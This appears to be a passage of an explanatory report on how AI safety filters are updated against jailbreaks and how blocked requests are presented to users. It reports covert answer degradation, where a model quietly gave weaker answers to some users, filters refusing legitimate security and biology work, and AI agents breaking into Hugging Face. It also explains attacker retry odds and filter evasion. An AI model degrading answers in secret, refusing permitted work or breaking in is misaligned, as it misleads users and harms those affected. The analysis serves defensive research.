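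Staff confirm every case before it enters the training data. Ming and colleagues kept this step because it makes the loop harder to poison. Without it, an attacker could complain that the filter had wrongly blocked an attack, and the next version might learn to allow it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that updates itself weekly or monthly from public jailbreak datasets and research papers, without human review. Anyone can publish a dataset, so this source is easier to tamper with, and it covers only public attacks.

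To avoid overfitting, Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples per update, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new harmful subject, the harmless examples are about the same subject. For instance, a request for help with gambling has a counterpart that discourages gambling. If the harmless examples were about cooking instead, the filter could do well in training by blocking every mention of gambling.

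Reports and complaints mostly concern the filter's mistakes, so a developer might train only on those. Ming and colleagues tested this on two threats where the old filter erred in opposite directions. They asked the old filter about each example eight times and called the example hard if the filter got it wrong or was unsure.

| Examples used for the update | Gambling requests caught | Harmless gambling questions flagged | Role-play attacks caught | Harmless role-play flagged |
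|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (old filter) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Hard ones only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard ones and some easy ones | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

Training only on hard examples reduced false alarms on role-play, but the filter then missed attacks that the old version had caught. Adding easy examples prevented this. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as training on the mixture of hard and easy ones, so selecting examples mainly saves training time.

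The same problem can arise between updates. To keep the filter from forgetting, Sangfor starts each update from the original language model and trains it on the examples kept from every earlier round. This also lets the company discard a bad update and return to the previous version. The filter's F1 score on the first threat was 96.7 just after it learned that threat and 96.2 after six rounds. Its scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by about a quarter of a point on the sixth.

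Sangfor's rule for releasing an update allows worse results than these. The new version must reach an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by up to 5 points from the previous version. Five updates could therefore lower an old score by 25 points in total. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

A filter with an F1 score of 95 can also produce many false positives. On a test set that is half harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones scores 95. At the same error rate on ordinary traffic, it would block 5 million of the example service's harmless exchanges a day. Developers of filters for rare harms therefore need a separate limit on false positives.

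### How filters become stricter over time

Reported attacks usually get a faster response than complaints about unnecessary refusals, so updates tend to add more blocking than they remove. If a filter started with a flag rate of 0.05% and each weekly update added 0.01 percentage points, no single update would look alarming, but the rate would reach 0.57% after a year. The example service would then be blocking 570,000 exchanges a day instead of 50,000.

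Recalibrating the threshold can keep the refusal rate from rising when the filter is updated. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reset the threshold after each update to keep the refusal rate on WildChat at its earlier level. To block new attacks at the same refusal rate, the updated filter has to allow some exchanges that the old one blocked. The developer should check that those exchanges are harmless, since some may be older attacks.

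A shadow deployment works well for detecting increases in the flag rate. In a sample of a million exchanges, 1% of a day's traffic, a filter with a flag rate of 0.05% would flag about 500 and one with a rate of 0.06% about 600. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Reviewers can then read the exchanges on which the old and new filters disagree, which are far fewer than the whole sample and include every decision in it that the update changed.

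However, it is a poor test of robustness, because attackers see only what the old filter does and have no reason to adapt to the new one until its release.

### How little data a quick update needs

Peng and colleagues tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak from a single example. They used six types of attack on three models, each with Llama Guard 2 filtering the prompts. For each type, another language model wrote 1,000 variations on the example, and the researchers trained the filter on these together with harmless prompts. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same type and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not seen.

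Most of the improvement came from the generated variations. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when they added the variations. They also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. These patterns overfit, working well on attacks like the example but much less well on altered versions.

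These results depend on the developer noticing successful attacks, and Peng and colleagues assumed that a later check would find them. They also warn that rapid response may not be enough on its own where a single harmful answer can directly cause great damage, because the first attack succeeds before the developer can learn from it.

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week without human labels, using the detector's own labels for the new prompts. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, as good a result as with human labels. It worked because the jailbreaks in their data changed slowly, so each week's detector caught nearly all of the next week's attacks.

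A detector that started with one week of labelled data instead of a month did not recover as well. When retrained monthly on its own labels, it missed 4.4% of jailbreaks, even at a higher false-positive rate of 0.3%. It missed 0.2% when retrained on human labels. When the detector mistakes an attack for a harmless prompt, the attack enters the next training set labelled harmless, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

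To catch entirely new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests whether a suspected jailbreak also makes a model answer other requests it would normally refuse. The test does not depend on how the prompt is worded. The system caught some kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed, but at a 1% false-positive rate it still missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall. The researchers suggest using it to alert staff rather than to retrain the filter automatically.

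Another approach is to retrain the filter whenever a prompt looks unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a filter updated this way kept a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts, against 80% for the best alternative. Ming and colleagues later found that it adapted to new jailbreaks but learned nothing about two new kinds of misinformation. Those requests were worded ordinarily, so the system never flagged them as unusual and did not retrain on them. The finding comes from Sangfor's comparison of its own product with AdaptiveGuard, so the company had an interest in the result, but the explanation follows from how AdaptiveGuard works.

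Most of this research uses a fixed collection of attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested guards against an automated attacker that revises its prompt after each failure. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with no guard, 97.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 93.4% with a newer guard that looks up relevant safety rules. Neither guard changed during the attack. Updating them would help, but Sangfor's quickest update takes 16 hours, and an automated attacker can make many attempts in that time.

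### The June update to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. In the report, the model had found vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

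The company disagreed with the order and argued in a statement that day that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all releases of leading models. Later tests supported its view that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the reported technique. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

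Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether the update was worth the disruption to programmers.

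The 99% also applies only to the technique in the report. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, an update was much less effective against altered versions of an attack than against the original, and the same may be true here. If exactly 99% of attempts fail, independently of one another, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A hundred attempts would be easier to detect afterwards than one, and according to Anthropic the result would be of little use.

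This update shows how an incident can make a filter stricter than its written policy requires. Anthropic's policy aims to allow most searches for flaws that other models can find, and the incident involved such a search. But the model was offline for all its users, which made extra false positives in coding seem minor by comparison. A developer that makes such an exception under pressure should plan to review it later. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce the false positives.

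The company also improved the first step of the loop by opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is setting up a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock.

### The August update

The biology update, by contrast, aimed to block fewer harmless questions. The launch filter had blocked almost all biology questions, so most of its mistakes were wrongful blocks. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result.

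The revised filter, announced on 7 August, allowed many more questions about symptoms, lab results and biology coursework, and let doctors get more help with clinical tasks. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable Opus 5. Biology fallbacks fell by an average of 85% in Anthropic's own tests, but a professional virologist may have noticed little change.

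The same drop can happen with or without more misses, as the invented example in the table shows. The old filter diverts 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 100 are harmful or dual use.

| Filter | Harmful or dual-use requests diverted | Harmless requests diverted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the update | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| After, if it still catches all 100 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| After, if it misses 40 | 60 | 90 | 150 |

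To tell the two outcomes apart, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish both miss rates. For the cyber update, it would have to publish both false-positive rates on the same ordinary coding requests. The company has good reason not to publish the test prompts, but the rates would reveal much less than the prompts would.

### Spam filters and senders who adapt

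Email providers have been updating filters to counter spammers for much longer than AI companies have. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts how simple statistical filters worked well at first, until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Once filters could detect these tricks, spammers switched to others.

The filters that Dalvi and colleagues studied give each word a score for how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email:

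word score = log(frequency in spam / frequency in legitimate email)

The filter adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message scores 6, the threshold is 0, and each innocent word the sender adds lowers the total by 0.4. The sender could then get the message through by adding fifteen such words.

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering and evasion as a game in which both sides weigh costs. In their experiments, getting a message through was worth 20 units to the sender, and in the simplest version each added word cost 1. The sender would add 15 words to get a message through, but would give up on one that needed 25. A filter can therefore succeed even if evasion remains possible, as long as evasion costs the sender more than it is worth.

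They then built a filter to counter the sender's best strategy. When a message looks innocent, this filter calculates which spam messages the sender could have altered to produce it, and includes their probabilities in its decision. The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed when wrongly blocking an email was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| Sender's tactic | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the anticipating filter |
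|---|---:|---:|
| Adds innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds innocent words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter had missed 94 messages before the sender changed anything, so anticipating the sender's changes removed almost all the benefit of adding words. Anticipation helped less against synonyms. The anticipating filter wrongly blocked at most one of the 2,412 legitimate emails. But it had a large advantage, because the researchers assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the sender was preparing for the ordinary filter.

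The researchers also let the senders and the filter take turns adapting. In the version where senders added innocent words to their spam, the two sides never reached a stable state. Once senders used certain innocent words often, the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The senders then dropped those words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the senders could use them again. A filter for an AI system could go through the same cycle if its developer trained it only on recent attacks, which is another reason to keep the old examples.

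### What spammers earn, and where the comparison fails

Whether spam continues depends on money as well as filtering. Let d be the share of emails that get past filters, r the share of delivered emails that lead to a sale, m the profit on a sale and c the cost of sending one email. Sending spam pays as long as

d × r × m > c

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the chance that a spam email leads to a sale, called the conversion rate, using emails from Storm, a large network of hijacked computers. Buytaert, in a blog post also called *Spamalytics*, gives the result as one sale for every 12.5 million emails. If each sale earned $50, a million emails would bring in $4, so the spammer would profit only if sending them cost less than $4.

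When the margin is this thin, small improvements in filtering can matter. Raising the share of spam that a filter blocks from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of emails that arrive, and so halves the sender's income. Some campaigns would then lose money and stop, even though some of their messages still got through.

Filtering is only one way to reduce that income. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced the whole business, including web addresses, hosting, payments and delivery of goods. They point out that most measures against spam deal with only one of these parts. When they bought goods advertised in spam, a single bank in Azerbaijan handled more than 60% of the payments. A seller can replace a blocked web address cheaply, but finding another bank willing to process the payments is much harder.

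The economic argument applies fairly well to misuse of AI for fraud or ransomware, where attackers also have to make a profit, but poorly to biological weapons. Someone building a weapon has no customers whose payments a bank could stop, and may need only a few useful answers. Halving the filter's misses would double the average number of attempts per success, which might not deter a person prepared to spend weeks trying.

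The relative harm of the two errors is also reversed. A missed spam message is a minor annoyance, whereas a wrongly blocked email may be a job offer. Dalvi and colleagues therefore treated a wrongful block as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a miss. With the benefits they assigned to correct decisions, their filter should block a message only if it is at least 85% likely to be spam at the lowest ratio, and 99.8% at the highest. In the earlier example of a dangerous subject, where a miss was 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold was about 0.01%.

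The developer of a spam filter can let new tricks through for a day, collect thousands of examples from annoyed users and retrain the filter. But a developer filtering out help with weapons cannot safely wait for real misses, and the people who benefit from a miss will not report it. That developer has to get most examples from red-teamers and outside researchers, and finish the update before someone with worse intentions finds the same weakness.

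## What the user sees when a request is blocked

When a filter blocks a request, the service can refuse, leave a partial answer on the screen, pass the request to a weaker model, or pause so that the user can edit it. This choice determines how much a false positive inconveniences an honest user and how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

### Comparing the responses

The last row of the table is a response that the user does not see at all, which Anthropic briefly tried in June 2026.

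| Response | Cost to an honest user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | This wording set off the filter |
| Partial answer | The useful part may be missing | Roughly where in the answer the filter acted |
| Labelled fallback | A weaker answer | This wording set off the filter |
| Pause with a chance to edit | An interruption and some rewriting | This wording set off the filter |
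| Hidden degradation | A worse answer that the user may trust | Little from any single attempt |

A partial answer reveals the most about the filter, because the point where the text stops suggests what triggered it. A pause suits someone at a keyboard who would rather reword a question than accept a weaker answer, but not an unattended coding agent, whose work stops until a person comes back.

A labelled fallback shows an attacker that the request was blocked, just as a refusal does, but it may make attackers easier to notice because honest users who get a usable answer have little reason to try again. In the earlier example, the filter blocks 49,100 harmless and 900 harmful exchanges a day. Suppose the attackers behind the harmful ones all reword their requests and try again. If half of the honest users also retry after a refusal, only 3.5% of the retries come from attackers. If only 5%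 of the honest users retry after a fallback, the attackers' share rises to 27%. These retry rates are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones from its logs.

The notice can also vary in detail. Quoting the exact passage that triggered the filter would help a student whose lecture notes caused the block, but it would also show an attacker what to change. Naming only the policy area and the source of the flagged text (the message, a file or a search result) reveals less to an attacker, and the student would still know to try again without the file.

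### How the fallback works on Fable 5

Automatic model switching is on by default for Fable 5 and its successor 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Claude reruns the blocked request on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice that the model has switched, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

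The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false positive can lower the quality of every later answer, including answers on unrelated subjects. Switching back may not help, because the blocked request is still part of the conversation and may trigger the filter again. Anthropic advises editing the earlier message before retrying.

That advice is less useful when the user did not write the text that caused the block. The checks cover everything the model reads, so an agent that reads many files and web pages has many chances to be blocked. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges at random, a job with 1,000 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.9995^1,000).

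If users turn off switching in the settings, a blocked request pauses the conversation. They can then edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Opus has its own filters and may also block the request. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, so a false positive can waste the user's time and money.

When a request is blocked, programmers who use Fable 5 through its API, the interface for other software, get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. The refusal comes with the code that normally signals success and a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could treat it as an ordinary reply.

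Some requests get no fallback. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, because that reasoning can help a competitor train a copy of the model.

### What fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Independent tests of Fable 5 show how much better a fallback can be than a refusal. Vals AI scored the model twice on its benchmarks, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%, the drop mentioned earlier, and its rank from second to 94th.

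The two scores differ only in how they treat blocked questions, so the gap of 37.6 points is the share of questions that the filter blocked and Opus then answered correctly. The filter therefore blocked at least 37.6% of a science exam, and about 40% if Opus's accuracy on those questions matched the overall score. With the fallback, a user would hardly have noticed the difference in accuracy.

However, exam questions understate how much performance is lost in a fallback, because an older model can already answer most of them. The gap of about five points on Agents' Last Exam, described earlier, comes from long practical tasks. The evaluators reported that the safeguards affected about 35% of these tasks, and that Fable 5's combined pass rate was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%.

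Averages across subjects hide most of the effect of blocking. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's overall Vals Index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A biologist would have been blocked far more often than a typical user.

Fallbacks also made it unclear which model the evaluators were measuring. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus answered about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and published a blended score of 64.9. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The blended score is the better measure of what customers receive, but it can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. These results come from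 the launch version of the filter, before Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August.

### Blocks during incident response

A fallback helps only if the second model will do the work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models' filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Both refused much of the work, so switching from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

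The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the team's systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

*The safety penalty*, an August 2026 essay from Cisco's security research group, Talos, draws a stronger conclusion from the same case. It argues that filters slow down defenders while attackers use unfiltered models, and that security teams should decide for themselves what their AI tools may do. Talos describes the blocks at Hugging Face secondhand and claims that changing models delayed the response, but doesn't say by how long.

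Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* describes a separate experiment in which Talos did encounter blocks. Models had to read about 80,000 simulated log records and judge whether the data were real or synthetic. In early tests, Fable's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning effort. Even with retries, half of the 20 planned reports were missing, so Talos left Fable out of the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 had no such failures at low or medium effort and five at the highest. A model that works longer may read and write more suspicious text, which gives a filter more chances to block the request.

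The experiment covered one task, so 21 in 31 is not a general block rate for security work. Talos used an account in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards for recognised professionals. But Anthropic's help page lists that programme for Opus, so Fable's filter may have treated the account like any other.

One remedy in the Talos essay resembles Anthropic's fallback, except that the customer controls it. Software detects refusals and sends the refused prompts to a less restricted model, which the customer also controls. The security team gets its answer, but the original provider no longer sees the request and cannot limit the help given. Some professionals avoid the newer filters. A security researcher told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on later models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

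### The hidden safeguard of June 2026

At its launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that did not notify the user. If asked for help with developing leading language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's disclosure of this. The company planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, shifting the model's activations as it wrote, or using a lightly retrained version of the model.

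Anthropic's stated concern was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and made all the affected requests, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share, but it could still be large for a few customers.

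Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism from developers of open models, from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, and from a former employee. The next day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 and the user would see a notice, as with flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology. According to a changelog dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version of the card described the original safeguard.

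Anthropic hid the safeguard partly for technical reasons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

Hiding from users that a request was blocked makes the edge of a filter harder to find, so a narrower safety margin may be enough. When blocks are visible, an attacker learns in one attempt whether the filter fired. When they are hidden, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer. If each judgement is independent and has a 70% chance of being right, the attacker needs about 15 attempts for a 95% probability that the majority are right.

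An honest user has the same difficulty and won't run the test, because they have no reason to suspect a filter. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objected that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned". A user who doesn't know about a block may build on a bad answer instead of trying another tool. The developer also learns less about false positives, because users can't complain about the ones they don't notice.

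A hidden filter can therefore make fewer errors than a visible one and still do more harm. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 1,000 answers, each of which wastes eight hours of someone's work, and a visible one wrongly diverts 3,000 requests, each of which wastes five minutes. The hidden errors would waste 8,000 hours and the visible ones 250. At those rates, the visible filter could make 96 times as many errors as the hidden one before it did more harm. The times are assumptions, and a slightly weaker answer would often do no harm, but the calculation shows why a lower false-positive rate alone could not justify the secrecy.

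Anthropic's commercial interest made the secrecy harder to defend, because the safeguard restricted competitors while the company kept using its own models for the same research. Interconnects asked why Anthropic had not used an ordinary visible classifier if the aim was safety. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but made a serious mistake by hiding the restriction.

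When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September 2026 it listed frontier model development, along with biology and distillation, among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It gave no figures, so we can't compare the visible safeguard with the hidden version, but a visible safeguard can evidently have a relatively low false-positive rate.

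### Does explaining a block change what users do?

The best-known evidence on explanations comes from social media. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts, using regression models to relate the explanations volunteer moderators gave for removals to what users did next. Explanations were associated with lower odds that a user's later posts would be removed. Explanations written by people had no significant advantage over those posted by bots, which is encouraging for AI filters that need automated explanations.

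This is a correlation, because moderators chose when to explain. Suppose that 20% of newcomers and 50% of habitual rule-breakers offend again, whether or not they receive an explanation. If 80 of the 100 people who receive explanations are newcomers, 26 of the 100 will offend again. If only 20 of the 100 people who receive none are newcomers, 44 will. The explanations would look very effective despite having no effect. Regression can adjust for differences that the researchers measured, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a moderator's impression that someone had made an honest mistake.

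A companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), asked 907 Reddit users about the removal of their post a few hours after it happened. 18% accepted the removal as appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to expect to post again. This is also a correlation, and it relies on what people said they would do.

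In *Social Media Governance*, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had broken Facebook's rules and compared their answers with their later conduct. Those who felt that Facebook had treated them fairly were less likely to break the rules again. This does not establish that fairer treatment improved their behavior, because people who already accept the rules may both judge enforcement more kindly and behave better.

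The causal evidence is stronger for removal itself. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just above and just below the threshold at which Facebook's systems act. These comments are nearly alike, so any difference in later outcomes is probably due to the intervention. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by its author and, in short threads, by other participants. Hiding a comment had small, statistically insignificant effects. The study did not vary the explanation, so it cannot show whether a better notice would have helped.

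An AI developer could test that directly by randomly assigning blocked users to different notices. Suppose that 20% of users who see a bare notice set off the filter again within a week, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 18%. A standard approximation for the number of users needed in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.19, and d is the difference between them, 0.02. The formula gives about 6,200 users per group, or 12,400 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The example service blocks 50,000 exchanges a day, so it could recruit that many users within days. The developer would also have to check what users did instead, because a fall in repeated blocks could mean they had understood the rule, given up on legitimate work or learned to avoid the filter.

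### Appeals

A user who disagrees with an explanation needs a way to contest the block. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove content and to let users appeal. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to certified outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions in the cases they closed.

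These outcome counts have no comparison group, so they do not show whether appeals make users more compliant. They also do not give the overall error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If a platform makes 1,000 removals, 100 of them wrong, and 40% of the wrongly treated users appeal but only 10% of the others do, 40 of the 130 appeals will be justified. The reversal rate will then be 31%, although only 10% of the removals were mistakes.

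Reviewing appeals against an output filter requires deciding what counts as a mistake. In the example service, over 98% of blocked exchanges are harmless, so reviewers who considered only whether the user meant harm would reverse nearly every block, while reviewers who checked whether the request fell under the written policy would uphold many of them because of the safety margin. The developer has to choose one standard and tell users which it applies, or people will keep appealing blocks that it considers correct.

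Reviewing appeals would be manageable. If 1% of the 50,000 daily blocks were appealed and each appeal took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 25 staff hours a day. Replying in time is harder, since a user wants an answer within seconds and may no longer need it by the time a reviewer replies. Anthropic's help page offers a feedback button for wrongful blocks. According to the page, the reports help Anthropic narrow the safeguards, which may spare the user the next block but does not release the answer that was just blocked. For someone whose legitimate work keeps setting off the filter, a single review that settled how the filter treats that kind of work would save more time than appealing each block.

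## Getting users to restrain themselves

Notices and appeals deal with requests that users have already sent. A provider can also try to persuade users not to send harmful requests. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Mechanism | Example in a chatbot | Why a user might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reconsider | The service asks "Do you want to send this?" before a risky request goes out | The question interrupts an impulse |
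| Stated norm | A line above the text box lists what the service does not allow | The user learns what the service expects |
| Warning of consequences | A notice says that a request may be illegal or cost the user their account | The user fears a penalty |
| Experience of being blocked | The filter stops a request | The user learns that the provider enforces the rule |

The field evidence below comes from social media and pornography sites, so the effects may be larger or smaller for chatbots. Most of the interventions combine two or more of these mechanisms.

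### Asking people to think again

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe a randomised trial at Twitter, where all three then worked. When an algorithm flagged a draft reply as offensive, a prompt showed the user the text again and let them edit it, delete it or post it anyway. The trial ran for six weeks and included 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt did not seem to discourage them from taking part.

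People posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. Annotators judged about a third of the edited replies inoffensive, so people cancelled or made inoffensive roughly 16% of the replies that drew a prompt. The overall reduction was smaller because Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day. The prompted group also wrote fewer replies that qualified for a prompt, 1.94 per user against 2.06. By a rough calculation, three quarters of the reduction came from replies that people cancelled or made inoffensive, and the rest from replies they never wrote.

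Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that, so Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing its wording or design from time to time.

Some of the measured improvement may be evasion. In a sample of 100 edited replies, there were 18 in which users had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks, and 3 that had become more offensive. The algorithm that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies, so any disguised word it missed would have counted as an improvement.

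Annotators agreed that 95% of the replies Twitter's algorithm selected were toxic. By contrast, over 98% of the exchanges blocked by the example service's filter for rare harms are harmless, so a prompt triggered at the same threshold would mostly ask honest users to reconsider legitimate questions.

Timing may matter too. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people in a simulated social media feed. One message encouraged deliberation, and others appealed to social norms, empathy or reputation. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. These messages appeared when people entered the platform, whereas Twitter's prompt appeared just before a user posted a particular reply. This difference in timing could explain the different results, but the two experiments also differed in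 setting and in what they measured.

### Stating the rules

The best-known trial of a stated norm took place on r/science, a Reddit community with 13 million subscribers. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*, Matias (2019) randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would display the rules at the top. The trial ran from 25 August to 23 September 2016, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Displaying the rules raised a first-time commenter's chance of following them by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5% to roughly 61%.

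*A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, a review of such methods, reports that the notice also increased newcomers' participation by 70%. If 100 newcomers would have commented without the notice, about 170 did with it. The number who broke the rules would then have risen from about 48 to 66, even though their share fell, so moderators would have had more comments to remove.

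The gain in compliance could have occurred without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose the original 100 newcomers behaved as before, so that 52.5 of them followed the rules on average. If 73% of the 70 additional newcomers also followed them, the overall rate would be 61%. In the trial, the notice improved the average newcomer comment, but some of the improvement may have come from attracting people who were more considerate.

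Besides stating norms, the notice told readers that moderators would remove jokes, abuse and off-topic comments, and that the community had 1,200 moderators. Some newcomers may have complied because they expected moderators to enforce the rules.

Stating an AI provider's rules is most likely to help with people who don't know them. A student may not know that a chatbot's filter also checks uploaded files, and could avoid a block after reading a short explanation. Someone looking for help with a weapon probably already knows that the provider forbids it.

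### Warning of consequences

Warnings about illegal sexual material are a harder test, because some of the people who see them have already decided to look for it. For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) built a fake website that offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography in return for uploading a sexual image of a woman. They randomly assigned 528 men who tried to visit the site to one of three groups.

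| What the men saw first | Share who still tried to enter |
|---|---:|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text saying that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal | 43% |
| The same text with an animation | 38% |

If the groups were equal in size, the 95% range for the text's effect is about 7 to 27 percentage points. The animation's additional 5 points could easily be due to chance. About four in ten men still tried to enter after a warning, although some may have thought it didn't apply to the image they planned to share.

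CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that grades evidence on crime prevention, rates these warnings "Effective" based on more than one study. Another of these studies is Prichard, Wortley and colleagues' *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), a trial with 419 participants. Both trials measured whether people entered a fake site, so neither could show whether those who turned away looked for similar material elsewhere.

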